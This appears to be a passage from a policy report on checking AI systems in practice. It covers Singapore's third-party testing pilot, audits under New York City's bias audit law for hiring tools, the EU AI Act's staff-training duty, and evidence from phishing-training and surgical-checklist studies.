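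A deployer can keep some of what a tester produces. The hospital can reuse its 100 labelled reports to test a new version of the application, along with what its doctors learned from working out what a correct summary contains. A deployer is less likely to keep the testing software, because ten of the testers used their own proprietary platforms and some did not want to reveal much about their methods. Repeating the hospital's test routinely would also have required substantial integration work or extra steps for staff. A test report alone can soon go out of date, because the vendor may change the model.

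CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, is the clearest published example of an organisation retaining what it learned from outside experts, although it was not part of the pilot. It tested its own product with guidance from IMDA and the consulting firm Deloitte. At first it did not know where to begin. It learned to list how customers used the product and then ask which failures would matter most, and chose incorrect emissions figures as its main risk. IMDA reports that CREX now assesses risks and tests systematically whenever it develops the product. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory, because CREX's staff did the work themselves and already understood the software. A clinic that buys its software would have less knowledge to build on.

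### Whether a small firm can afford it

Many of the pilot's tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours, and a few took hundreds. At an assumed $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $7,500 to $15,000, probably more than the bicycle-parts firm pays for its chatbot. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that the cost and complexity were "too much headache" for organisations without deep expertise or large budgets.

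In 2025 the organisers were working towards paying part of the testers' fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. But the Sandbox requires each application to add something new to the organisers' knowledge. This makes sense for a programme meant to develop standards, but it would probably exclude an ordinary shop's chatbot, the kind most small firms have.

In October 2026, Singapore expanded its range of pre-approved products for small firms and added a list of more than 100 AI tools it considers credible, according to The Straits Times' *More support for SMEs to adopt AI with new industry tie-ups* (2026). Some firms will also get free trials with technical support. A vendor could make testing affordable in the same way by paying for one thorough test and sharing the results with all its customers. Each customer would then need only a short test with its own documents and questions.

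### Choosing a tester without expertise

A buyer who cannot test an application will also struggle to judge whether someone else has tested it well. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may just run public test sets or generic attacks. This could produce a long report whose numbers have little to do with the buyer's application.

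The AI Verify Foundation launched an accreditation scheme for testers on 14 October 2026. The first five firms were AIDX, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证* (2026). Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has demonstrated competence. It should help buyers avoid the weakest testers, but all five firms had taken part in the foundation's pilot, so it is not yet clear how the scheme will treat firms that did not. The buyer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*.

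Even specialists make mistakes that a buyer would be unlikely to notice. In the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA repeats the figure in its starter kit. But 10,000 independent prompts have only a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of producing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A firm that relied on the published figure and saw no failures in 10,000 prompts would think it had almost certainly ruled out a failure that such a test misses about 37% of the time.

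A buyer can still ask which of her own documents and customers' messages the tester will use, who will check the judge's scores, and what result would make the tester advise against using the product. She could also plant a fault, such as changing the refund period in a test copy of the chatbot from 30 days to 60, without telling the tester. If the report does not mention the change, she has learned something about the tester without having to understand its methods.

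## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools tested for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results, whereas the organisations in Singapore's programme volunteered for testing and could keep their results private. The city began enforcing this requirement, Local Law 144, in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

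### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) contains the text and the rules for applying it, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote and enforces. Under these rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight therefore appears to be outside the law, even though the score could settle every close case.

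For the law to apply, the job must be at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies based in the city, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not applied yet. The law has no exemption for small employers, so a recruitment agency with six employees has the same duties as a bank.

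| Part of the law | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Yearly audit | An independent auditor tests the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it |
| Published summary | The employer's website gives the date, the source of the data, each group's numbers, rates and impact ratios, and how many people's sex or race was unknown |
| Notice | Candidates who live in the city learn, at least ten business days ahead, that the employer uses a tool and what it assesses |
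| Penalties | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with every day of unlawful use counting separately |

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", but the employer does not have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one.

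The vendor has no duties under the law. It may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure one took place. The auditor must not have helped make the tool and must not have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### From employment testing to a standard form

American federal agencies used this calculation long before AI hiring tools existed, comparing groups' selection rates to look for discrimination in employment tests. Under their "four-fifths rule", they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group as evidence that a test harms one group more than another. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls this "merely a rule of thumb".

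DCWP turned the comparison into a table that an employer can commission without having its own statistician. The auditor counts applicants and selections by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, then calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. Here, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor sends an auditor data from several customers. The employer can then meet its duty to publish the results by linking to them.

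Britain's draft questionnaire had left each firm to define fairness for itself. In New York, DCWP defined it for all employers, which removed the step that people without training find hardest. However, the city adopted the ratio without the 80% threshold or any other threshold. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though they must still comply with anti-discrimination laws.

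The audit's calculation fits less well when a tool gives scores. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, but few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic cutoff for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

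Small groups cause a different problem. Another of DCWP's examples has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Two of the four score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If one more had, the ratio would have been 1.00. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four women are just over that limit. A small employer could therefore publish an alarming ratio because of one person's score.

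### What pooled and test data can hide

DCWP's answer to small numbers is to let employers combine their data. This is sensible in principle, for the same reason that a small hospital might pool its sepsis cases with others', but the total can conceal what each employer does. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
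| Employer Y | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers could publish a ratio of 1.0. This ratio might fairly describe the tool's average effect, but a woman could not use it to judge her chances at employer X.

Pooling can also produce a gap that neither employer has. If one employer selects half of its 100 male applicants and half of its 20 female applicants, and the other selects a tenth of its 20 men and a tenth of its 100 women, each has a ratio of 1. Together they select 52 of 120 men and 20 of 120 women, so the pooled ratio is about 0.38.

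An employer may rely on an audit of data pooled from several employers if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no minimum for each employer's share, and the employers need not have used the tool for the same kind of job. A recruitment agency could contribute 60 applicants to a pool of 10,000, and its own results would have almost no effect on the impact ratio it published. The law does not require the agency to calculate a separate ratio for its own applicants.

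If real use of the tool has produced too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, meaning data from any other source. DCWP lets the auditor decide what counts as too few and sets no requirements for the test data, except that the summary must explain where they came from and why the auditor used them. DCWP wanted to leave room for good practice to develop. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

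Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total across 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest had unclear data sources. One auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could show almost nothing about the tool. In reports based on real records, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical results, possibly because their data had been pooled.

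### A search of 391 employers

To find out how many employers had published anything, Wright and colleagues drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether anything had been missed.

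They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents.

These numbers look very low, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and only some of them are violations:

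| Possible reason | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but is withholding it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No |
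| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not have seen notices sent by email. They also could not tell how much weight an employer gives to a score, which determines whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were probably right.

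Most employers in the sample recruit graduates for professional jobs, so rates may differ in shops or warehouses. Wright and colleagues found no audits from employment agencies, the kind of small deployer that might routinely reject applicants by score.

### Low ratios and missing applicants

In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios (about 2%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These results are compatible because each audit can include many ratios. A full audit has 23: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If half of all audits had one low ratio each, about 2% of the ratios would be low.

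In 83% of the audits, the published ratios also leave out people who did not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and 50 other applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation wherever an audit disclosed the missing numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the rest, the share was 28%. This second figure is more realistic, but it is still far higher than the share of low ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits.

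Some audits contain mistakes. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, yet 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1. Many of these ratios resulted from different interpretations of which groups to include in the comparison. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code, so a sceptical auditor can check the results.

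### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who carry out these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, who worked with Groves's team, the auditors said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. More than one audit firm had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let others pick favourable data.

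These accounts are from memory, give no counts, and come from people who benefit if employers believe that tools need testing. But if accurate, they would explain why the published ratios are so good. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell search began, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

An employer may have a rational motive for hiding a bad result. A ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt the EEOC to investigate. The city can fine an employer at most about $547,500 a year for using an unaudited tool every day, and Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. Their example is weak because the EEOC case they cite settled for $365,000, less than the maximum fine. The argument is stronger if the cost of a lawsuit is compared with the fine an employer expects, which depends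 on whether DCWP is looking for violations.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review found the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

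Even if the telephone line worked perfectly, it would receive few complaints, because applicants who received no notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. So the enforcement agency, like the employers, had trouble judging an audit, even though it had experts available.

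The 32 companies came from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the ACLU. DCWP therefore checked only employers that had published something, and its review missed any that had ignored the law entirely.

### What the city has done since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to direct complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because better complaint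 handling does little about employers that nobody complains about.

Both accounts come from firms that warn employers to expect stricter enforcement and would gain business from it. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the most common auditors in Gerchick's collection.

By August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed three violations that people can report and linked to an online form. The page still carried the rules and answers from 2023 and had no register of audits. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but the study will miss rejected applicants if it covers only people who already have jobs.

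Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### A new practice, or only a new document

On the favourable reading, New York created a practice of auditing hiring tools for bias, and a market for those audits, where there had been almost none. DCWP briefed audit firms at a roundtable in May 2023, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors that had produced public reports by late 2024. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company built to run the required tests. Outsiders can now find faults in the audits because the law made employers publish them.

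Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That is a changed decision, the fourth level of uptake, but it may not have made hiring fairer, because the people who replaced the software could be more biased. No law requires an employer to publish impact ratios for decisions made by people.

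On the other reading, the law rewards employers for publishing a document. An employer can link to a vendor's pooled audit, ignore the ratios and hire as before, which is the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described. Some may not renew the document. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A published audit can also do harm if people take it as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

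The evidence fits the second reading better for most employers, because the audits describe tools so loosely that few readers could act on them. But almost all of it concerns documents rather than hiring. To find out whether hiring changed, a researcher would need each employer's selection rates by group and job, at the cut-off the employer used, from before its first audit and for several years after. She would also need the same figures for employers elsewhere that use the same tool. If the impact ratio for women rose from 0.70 to 0.80 in New York and from 0.70 to 0.78 in other cities, the researcher could attribute about 0.02 of the increase to the law. Even this could understate the law's effect, because a vendor that fixes its tool for customers in New York will probably fix it for everyone.

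A quicker test would use the auditors' files, which contain the bad results that employers never posted. An auditor could ask each of those employers whether it then changed the tool, stopped using it or did nothing. DCWP could collect the answers in confidence, so that employers could help the study without risking a lawsuit.

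## The European duty to train staff who use AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to develop their staff's knowledge of the AI systems they work with. New York's law, by contrast, requires employers to test a hiring tool, but not to train the recruiters who read its scores to understand it. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, describe the European duty as the first of its kind to cover a whole economy. They cite a European Commission survey in which nearly a quarter of European workers used AI for work.

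### The duty as first written

The Act calls this knowledge AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The original Article 4 required providers (mainly the organisations that develop AI systems) and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The duty covered employees and anyone else who used AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. An organisation had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect.

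The Act did not define "sufficient". The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers first published in May 2025, gave four minimum steps:

- make sure that staff understand in general what AI is, how it works and which systems the organisation uses
- consider whether the organisation develops AI or only uses it
- consider the risks of each system and what staff need to know about them
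- plan the training around these answers, people's existing knowledge and the setting

Even a firm whose staff only used ChatGPT to translate text or write advertisements had to tell them about specific risks such as hallucination. The Commission warned that asking staff to read a product's instructions might not be enough. But it did not require employers to measure what staff had learned, appoint an AI officer or obtain a certificate, and an internal record of the training was sufficient.

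National authorities were due to start enforcing the duty in August 2026. The Commission expected penalties to be more likely if a lack of training had led to an incident.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, changed the wording of Article 4 about a week before enforcement was due to begin. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table compares the original Article 4 with the new text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

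| | From February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an organisation must do | Take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy, as far as it can | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level that each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | The organisation need not guarantee any specific level |
| Who is covered | Staff and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same |
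| What governments must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states must help, especially small firms, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

The preamble explains that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones.

The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because the Commission had never required anyone to measure literacy. For example, an employee might send a customer a refund policy that a chatbot invented. Under the old text, an authority could have argued that he knew too little, whatever course he had attended. The new text gives the employer a better defence if it provided a suitable course.

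An employer that does nothing to train staff who use AI breaks the law. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that a lack of AI literacy can also count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. It advises organisations to record the training's content, length and participants, and to evaluate the training regularly.

Deployers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have a stricter duty to train the people who operate and oversee them. The Omnibus kept this duty but postponed it for hiring tools until December 2027. It will matter more than Article 4 to a six-person recruitment agency that rejects applicants based on scores from such a tool.

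### What the training programmes measure

The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) collects examples of AI literacy programmes from organisations that volunteer them. It had 28 entries in April 2025 and more than 40 after an update that November. The Commission does not evaluate or endorse the programmes, and an organisation that copies one does not automatically comply with Article 4.

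| Organisation | Content | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov AI, Italy, up to 15 employees | Calls with customers' staff about how its software for legislative work functions, and why it can invent facts | The chief executive phones customers to ask whether their understanding has improved |
| AI & Partners, Netherlands, 16 to 49 employees | Different training for managers, technical staff, lawyers and others, with workshops and scenarios | Tests of concepts, of spotting risks and of applying the lessons |
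| Booking.com, legal and public affairs teams | A three-part video and podcast series on AI basics, the company's own models and the law | How many people watch or listen, and how many join a discussion group |
| Generali, a large insurer | Basic courses for everyone, with harder ones for people who use or build AI | Attendance, completion, satisfaction, skills and changes of role |

None of these four entries says how many hours the training took. AI & Partners comes closest to measuring conduct, but it calls the impact "substantial" without publishing scores. Generali reports that about 40% of participants saw their role evolve after the training. That could be because ambitious employees choose to take courses, and the figure does not show whether anyone became better at noticing a wrong answer.

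Asimov AI's approach is probably the most realistic for a small firm. The company says it could not afford separate AI literacy sessions, so it covers the subject when it teaches customers to use its product. Customers learn about the tool they are about to use, with examples from their own work. But the vendor may understate the faults of its own product, and customers who give feedback to the chief executive by phone may say the training helped out of politeness.

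### Does AI training help people catch mistakes?

Velasco and colleagues conclude that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 requires. This is partly because researchers designed most existing tests of AI literacy for students or the general public. Company courses also tend to teach people how to get more work out of AI rather than how it fails.

Some controlled evidence suggests that training can increase knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the role of a language model in training scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, about 7% higher than the control group's 51.4. Among the listed items, the largest gain was in data literacy, with averages of 5.5 and 4.4. The averages for recognising persuasion by AI were 5.53 and 5.42, a difference that could be due to chance. The scale does not measure how many wrong outputs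 people catch, so an employee could score well and still miss an incorrect refund date.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output even though it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this with tutors and lay people recruited online, who made decisions about tutoring with or without AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. People without AI suggestions made fewer mistakes on the same questions. The tutors' advantage came from knowing the job, and the experiment did not test a training course. But if people who know the subject still get two thirds of these cases wrong, a short talk about hallucination will probably not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

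*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that education could still help, since people often don't know how a model's outputs can be flawed. It suggests plain summaries of how well a model performs, because few users know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for them. This proposal has not been tested in a trial.

Most attempts to reduce over-reliance change how people use the system. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main approaches. One gets users to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other shows them explanations or how certain the model is. A deployer usually can't redesign the vendor's screen, but it could have staff write down their own answer before they look at the AI's. That might reduce over-reliance more than a lecture would, but it would take up some of the time the firm bought the AI to save.

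### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Computer security has much better evidence on staff training. Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords, and many employers send harmless imitations to see who falls for them.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the researchers ran ten simulated phishing campaigns. They studied the organisation's mandatory annual course and embedded training, which appears when someone falls for a simulated email. They found no significant relationship between having recently taken the annual course and falling for the emails.

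Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that the training reduced failures by only 1.7%. The effect is small whether that figure means percentage points or a share of the failures. If 100 of every 1,000 untrained employees clicked, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points would leave 83 who clicked, and a 1.7% reduction in the number of clicks would leave about 98.

One likely reason is that few people read the material. HR Dive reports that about 75% spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging. An attendance record could list these people as trained. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least one harmful link, according to SC Media UK's *Research*.

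The comparison with AI training is fair in several ways. In both cases, an employer teaches a general lesson to non-specialists, who have to remember it weeks later while thinking about something else. Most emails are harmless and many AI answers are correct, so people get used to trusting them. The trial also measured what employees did, which the AI literacy programmes rarely do.

However, most office workers had heard of phishing before this trial, so it mainly measured the value of reminding them. Someone who has never heard that chatbots invent facts might gain more from a first lesson. AI mistakes can also be easier to catch than phishing emails, because an employee can check a drafted reply against the firm's refund terms, and nobody designed the mistake to deceive her. But some failures, such as a successful prompt injection, may leave no visible mistake.

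### Practice, feedback and repetition

Other phishing studies have reached conflicting results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long study at a large workplace, tested a voluntary training page that appeared after an employee clicked. The page did not help, although a specialist company had designed it according to recognised good practice. In the group that received training, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. The researchers suggest that some employees may have taken the page as a sign that their employer had protected them from a real attack.

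*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging. More than 1,300 employees received simulated phishing emails for a year, with immediate feedback. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. However, the rate also varied with the company's hiring and holiday periods, and the researchers could not rule out all other explanations. A monthly rate depends, too, on how convincing that month's emails are.

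The San Diego employees were also tested repeatedly and given training after a mistake, but SC Media UK reports no improvement over time. Their trial deserves more weight because it was much larger and had an untrained comparison group. Repetition and feedback may therefore help, but they do not guarantee improvement.

Some older experiments compared particular ways of training people. The table gives four from the review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021).

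| What the researchers compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness training over 10 days or 63 days | 892 | Only the longer period helped |
| Targeted or generic training | Not given | Only targeted training helped |
| A comic or plain text | 30 | Only the comic helped |
| A story told by a security expert or by a colleague | 1,945 | The expert's story worked better |

These results favour longer and more specific training, but each comes from a single study, and one had only 30 participants. It is also unclear why training works when it does. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) cites recent studies that found an improvement even though most participants had not read the material. The test itself may have reminded them to be careful. The same paper cites evidence that threatening people with consequences for failing does more harm than good, and that frequent tests can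 cause fatigue and mistrust.

There is even less evidence for having staff practise on their own work. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Staff compared 14 requirements from other parts of the AI Act with their current work and proposed ways to meet them, and the researchers then followed the implementation of three. Participants prioritised requirements that helped users or their own development work, and saw those that mainly served verification as box-ticking. The study had no comparison group, its first author was the company's AI governance officer, and the participants build AI. It suggests that people take a rule more seriously when they can see whom it helps, but it does not show that they make fewer mistakes afterwards.

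A small deployer could combine these ideas cheaply. The letting agency could take 20 replies drafted by its assistant, change one fact in each of five, such as a deposit or a notice period, and ask staff to find the errors. It would show them the answers immediately and repeat the exercise with new replies three months later. It should also count false alarms, because someone who marks all 20 replies as wrong will find all five errors. One employee's score could rise from two to four by luck. But if ten employees together find 20 of 50 errors the first time and 40 of 50 the second, they have probably improved, unless the second set was easier. People look harder when they know they are being tested, so the scores would overstate how many errors they catch in everyday work.

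### Whether everyone should have to train staff

Supporters of a general duty want all staff who use AI to have a minimum knowledge of it. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomes the decision to amend Article 4 instead of deleting it, though it has an interest in the duty because it offers AI courses. The best argument for a minimum is that an employee who doesn't know that chatbots invent facts has no reason to check their answers. Telling her takes a few minutes, so even a small benefit could justify the time.

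Critics expect organisations to respond to the duty by recording attendance. Velasco and colleagues support AI literacy but warn that course sellers have a strong incentive to make their courses look compliant and little reason to test whether people learn from them. They oppose certificates for now because these would lend credibility to untested courses. In the San Diego trial, the mandatory annual course appeared to make no difference, which supports their concern.

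A government can also offer training without requiring it. Britain aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 through partnerships with technology companies, and gives a digital badge to people who complete short free courses. This avoids burdening small firms, but the people who most need training may be the least likely to choose it. The badge also does not show that its holder will catch a mistake at work.

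The evidence supports a short first lesson for everyone more than a yearly repeat of the same course. It makes sense to spend further training time on people whose mistakes could do the most harm. Velasco and colleagues similarly propose three levels of training: a baseline for everyone, more for people whose jobs require AI, and the most for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. Only the third level would require an assessment of competence. For an employee who uses the letting agency's email assistant every day, the agency would keep a record of her training and a written explanation of why it suited her job. Neither document would show whether she can spot a wrong deposit in a reply. There is not yet a reliable way to measure what people learn, and Velasco and colleagues want governments to commission one.

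## The surgical safety checklist and trials of spreading good practice

There is little evidence on whether AI training changes daily work. Medicine has much more evidence on a similar question, because researchers have counted deaths and infections as hospitals adopted research-based procedures. The best known of these is the surgical safety checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) released in 2008.

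The checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are facts to check, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour. Others make people talk to each other, as when everyone gives their name and role or the surgeon describes what could go wrong.

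Some AI checklists descend from medical ones. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reports that one prominent checklist for AI ethics drew on the work of Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped lead the WHO project.

### The first eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

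Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader for the project and the support of its management. The researchers told each leader where the hospital's care had fallen short in the first phase, then helped train staff with a video, a conference call and a visit.

The researchers also recorded how often staff took six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Two of the hospitals, which the paper identifies only by number, had very different results:

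| Before and after the checklist | Hospital 5 | Hospital 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who got all six steps | 0% and 0% | 94% and 94% |
| Antibiotics given correctly | 30% and 96% | 98% and 97% |
| Infections at the site of surgery | 20.5% and 3.6% | 4.0% and 2.0% |
| Any complication | 21.4% and 5.5% | 11.6% and 7.0% |

Hospital 5's result is easier to explain because most of its patients had not been getting antibiotics at the right time. Once they did, infections fell by 82%. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that correct timing reduces these infections by 33% to 88%. The hospital still never completed all six steps for any patient, so a checklist can apparently do a lot of good by fixing one serious omission.

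At hospital 1, staff took the six steps as often as before, but complications fell by 40%. Better teamwork may explain this, since the introductions and briefings were new, but the researchers could not measure how often teams did them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, though complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, which is some evidence against this explanation.

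### Ontario and South Carolina

From July 2010, Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed.

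South Carolina invited all its hospitals to join a voluntary twelve-step programme to introduce the checklist. The fourteen that completed it handled about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according to Becker's ASC's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and colleagues, 2017) compared these fourteen with the other hospitals.

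| | Eight cities | Ontario | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites | 101, around the time reporting became compulsory | 14 that finished a voluntary programme |
| Comparison | The same operating rooms earlier | The same hospitals earlier | 44 other hospitals over the same years |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.38% and 2.84%, against 3.50% and 3.71% elsewhere |
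| Could the result be chance? | Unlikely | Quite possibly | Unlikely |

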